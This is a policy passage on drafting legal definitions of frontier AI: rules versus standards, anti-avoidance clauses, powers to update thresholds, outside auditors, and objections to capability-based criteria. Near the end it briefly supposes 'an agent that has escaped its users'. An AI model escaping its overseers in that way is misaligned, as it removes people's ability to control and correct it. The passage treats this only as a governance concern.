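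Suppose a precise rule costs $3 million more to write than a standard and saves $100,000 in legal and testing work each time someone applies it. The rule pays for itself after 30 uses. A rule for hiring software might reach 30 uses in a day, while a rule for frontier AI models might take a year or two and could be out of date by then. Standards therefore look better for frontier AI than for most software on cost alone.

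*The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives a speed limit of 55 miles per hour as an example of a useful rule. It is easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. The example comes from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who also defends rules as a way to divide power among decision-makers in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). Whoever applies a criterion has to decide what a word like "significantly" means, a decision its writers could have made themselves by setting a number. In a company's safety policy, the company normally applies the criteria, which is a good reason to pair vague words with an outside judge.

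In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that governments start mostly with broad principles, closely monitor how developers follow them, quickly build up expert regulators, and write more specific rules over time. They reason that the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are new, and regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at designing them. They consider close oversight important because they assume developers' incentives differ from the public interest. If these assumptions are wrong, they say, it might be better to rely more on rules.

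*Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) identifies a problem with that plan. A regulator that sets a standard after watching what companies do can learn how much safety costs them. But a company that is large relative to its market will act strategically to influence the standard, for instance by doing less for safety than it could. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, so this is a serious worry. Fixed rules prevent that kind of influence, though companies can still design around them, as Nvidia did with its chips.

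The two-threshold design can use both rules and judgment. A rule suits the lower threshold, because developers need to know in advance when to call in testers, and a false alarm does little harm. The upper threshold applies to unfamiliar systems when the stakes are large, so it needs some judgment, preferably by someone other than the developer.

### Clauses against deliberate avoidance

Precise wording encourages people to stay just outside what a rule covers. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the Soviet Union then built a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a full circle. Since an object wasn't "in orbit" until it had gone around once, the missile complied. A 1979 agreement banned such missiles by name.

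Tax authorities face this problem constantly, and many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule that lets them disregard an arrangement that follows the wording of the tax code but exists mainly to defeat its purpose. Britain's rule, enacted in 2013, applies only if a tax advantage was one of the arrangement's main purposes and entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". An independent panel gives its opinion before the tax authority applies the rule. In the United States, Congress wrote a related doctrine into the tax code in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer must have had a substantial purpose other than saving tax.

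The American test carries over well to AI. Suppose a law covers agents that act "without human intervention", and a developer adds a worker who clicks "approve" on every action without reading it. The click doesn't change what the agent does, and the developer had no other reason for it. An AI version of the clause could read:

> Disregard any feature of a system's design, training, ownership or use if one of its main purposes is to keep the system outside this definition and the feature does not make the harm materially less likely.

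The second condition protects honest compliance. A developer that removes a model's hacking ability to stay below a threshold has done what the drafter wanted.

Such a clause doesn't cover models that escape the criterion by accident, like an efficient model from a company that was short of chips. Purpose is also hard to prove without internal documents. In criminal law, an American court might strike the clause down as too vague. Schuett quotes the Supreme Court's 1926 objection to laws whose meaning people "must necessarily guess at". The clause is safer in a law that mainly imposes a duty to test or report.

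A milder option is to add a purpose clause, which states what the definition is for and directs courts to interpret it accordingly. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends such clauses for AI thresholds but notes that little empirical evidence shows how well they work.

### Who may change the wording

Any number in a criterion will need changing. In 1991, American export rules defined a "supercomputer" as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. The government had raised the figure to 85,000 million, in six steps, by the end of 2000. By then, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no figure would have worked, but the government kept the measure until 2006. Bommasani and colleagues rightly ask for ways to replace a metric as well as update its value.

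A legislature can write a broad definition and let an agency fill in the details. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, contrasts the European Commission's power to amend the AI Act's thresholds with California's SB 53, which requires only a yearly reassessment. A power to update thresholds should allow both increases and decreases, but the FRONTIER Act allows only increases.

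In the United States, the statute has to grant this power clearly. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives the example of a federal law that regulated "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that these included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the law ambiguous and deferred to the department's reading because it was reasonable. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, a court would instead choose the reading it found more faithful to the statute. If a law leaves "frontier model" vague and doesn't say which agency defines it, a judge could end up writing the definition.

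Legislators may hesitate to grant a broad power to update a definition, because an official could use it to stretch a law about catastrophes to cover everyday chatbots. The Institute for Law & AI suggests writing a limit on this power into the law. For example, updates might cover only models that are the most advanced so far in at least one domain, or that materially and substantially increase the risk of a named harm.

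Updating also takes time. American agencies normally have to publish a proposal, invite comments and answer them, which can take months to years. A legislature can shorten the process by statute or set a deadline. It should also specify what happens if the agency misses the review date. Otherwise the agency can leave an outdated number in force for years by doing nothing. Even when a review is required, it often becomes a formality.

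### Letting outsiders decide

If the developer applies the criterion, careful wording can limit its discretion, but the developer still has an interest in the answer. Brundage and colleagues propose giving outside auditors access to confidential information and letting them choose their own measures, instead of only confirming the tests a company has picked. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

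They also want every finding to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. For replication, a finding of "below the threshold" might assume that the model uses a particular scaffold and that its weights are not public. If the developer released a much better scaffold, the finding would expire that day, regardless of when the next review was due.

Outsiders can't yet verify everything. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, of which they consider the top two not yet feasible, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. An outside decision therefore still depends partly on trusting what the company shows, though a conclusion from someone with less to gain deserves more weight.

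### The case against functional criteria

Some people would give up on defining dangerous capabilities. A capability is only a proxy for risk, since the same skill can help an attacker break into a network and help its owner repair it. Testers usually can't measure a capability until the model exists, which is too late to govern training. The measurements are also unreliable. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) discusses a study which found that tests before release had become more sophisticated while monitoring after release remained underdeveloped. As a result, there is little evidence that the test results still hold once people are using the systems. A critic could fairly conclude that functional criteria require courts and officials to settle questions that scientists can't.

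A law could instead regulate particular uses, such as hiring, or make developers pay for the harm their systems cause. It could also define the covered models by the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes these risk thresholds from capability and compute thresholds. Or the law could cover unfamiliar models. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares this approach with American chemicals law, under which a substance counts as new until it appears on a government list. A new kind of model would count as "frontier" until regulators understood it.

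Each of these is useful, but none replaces a functional criterion. Rules about uses don't restrain a thief who has stolen the weights, or an agent that has escaped its users. Payment after the event works for ordinary accidents, but no company could pay for a disaster that cost trillions of dollars. Risk is what we should care about, but it is even harder to measure than capability. Raman and colleagues point out that estimates for rare catastrophes tend to give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. The list of familiar models only postpones the question, because an official who has studied a new model still has to decide whether it is dangerous, which depends largely on what it can do.

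The critics have a stronger case about how much should depend on the answer. If two competent testers could disagree about whether a model "can" do something, a prison sentence shouldn't depend on which of them is right. A law can instead penalize conduct that an inspector can check, such as skipping a required test, hiding a result or releasing a model before the outside decision. The capability finding would then determine only which safeguards the developer needs.
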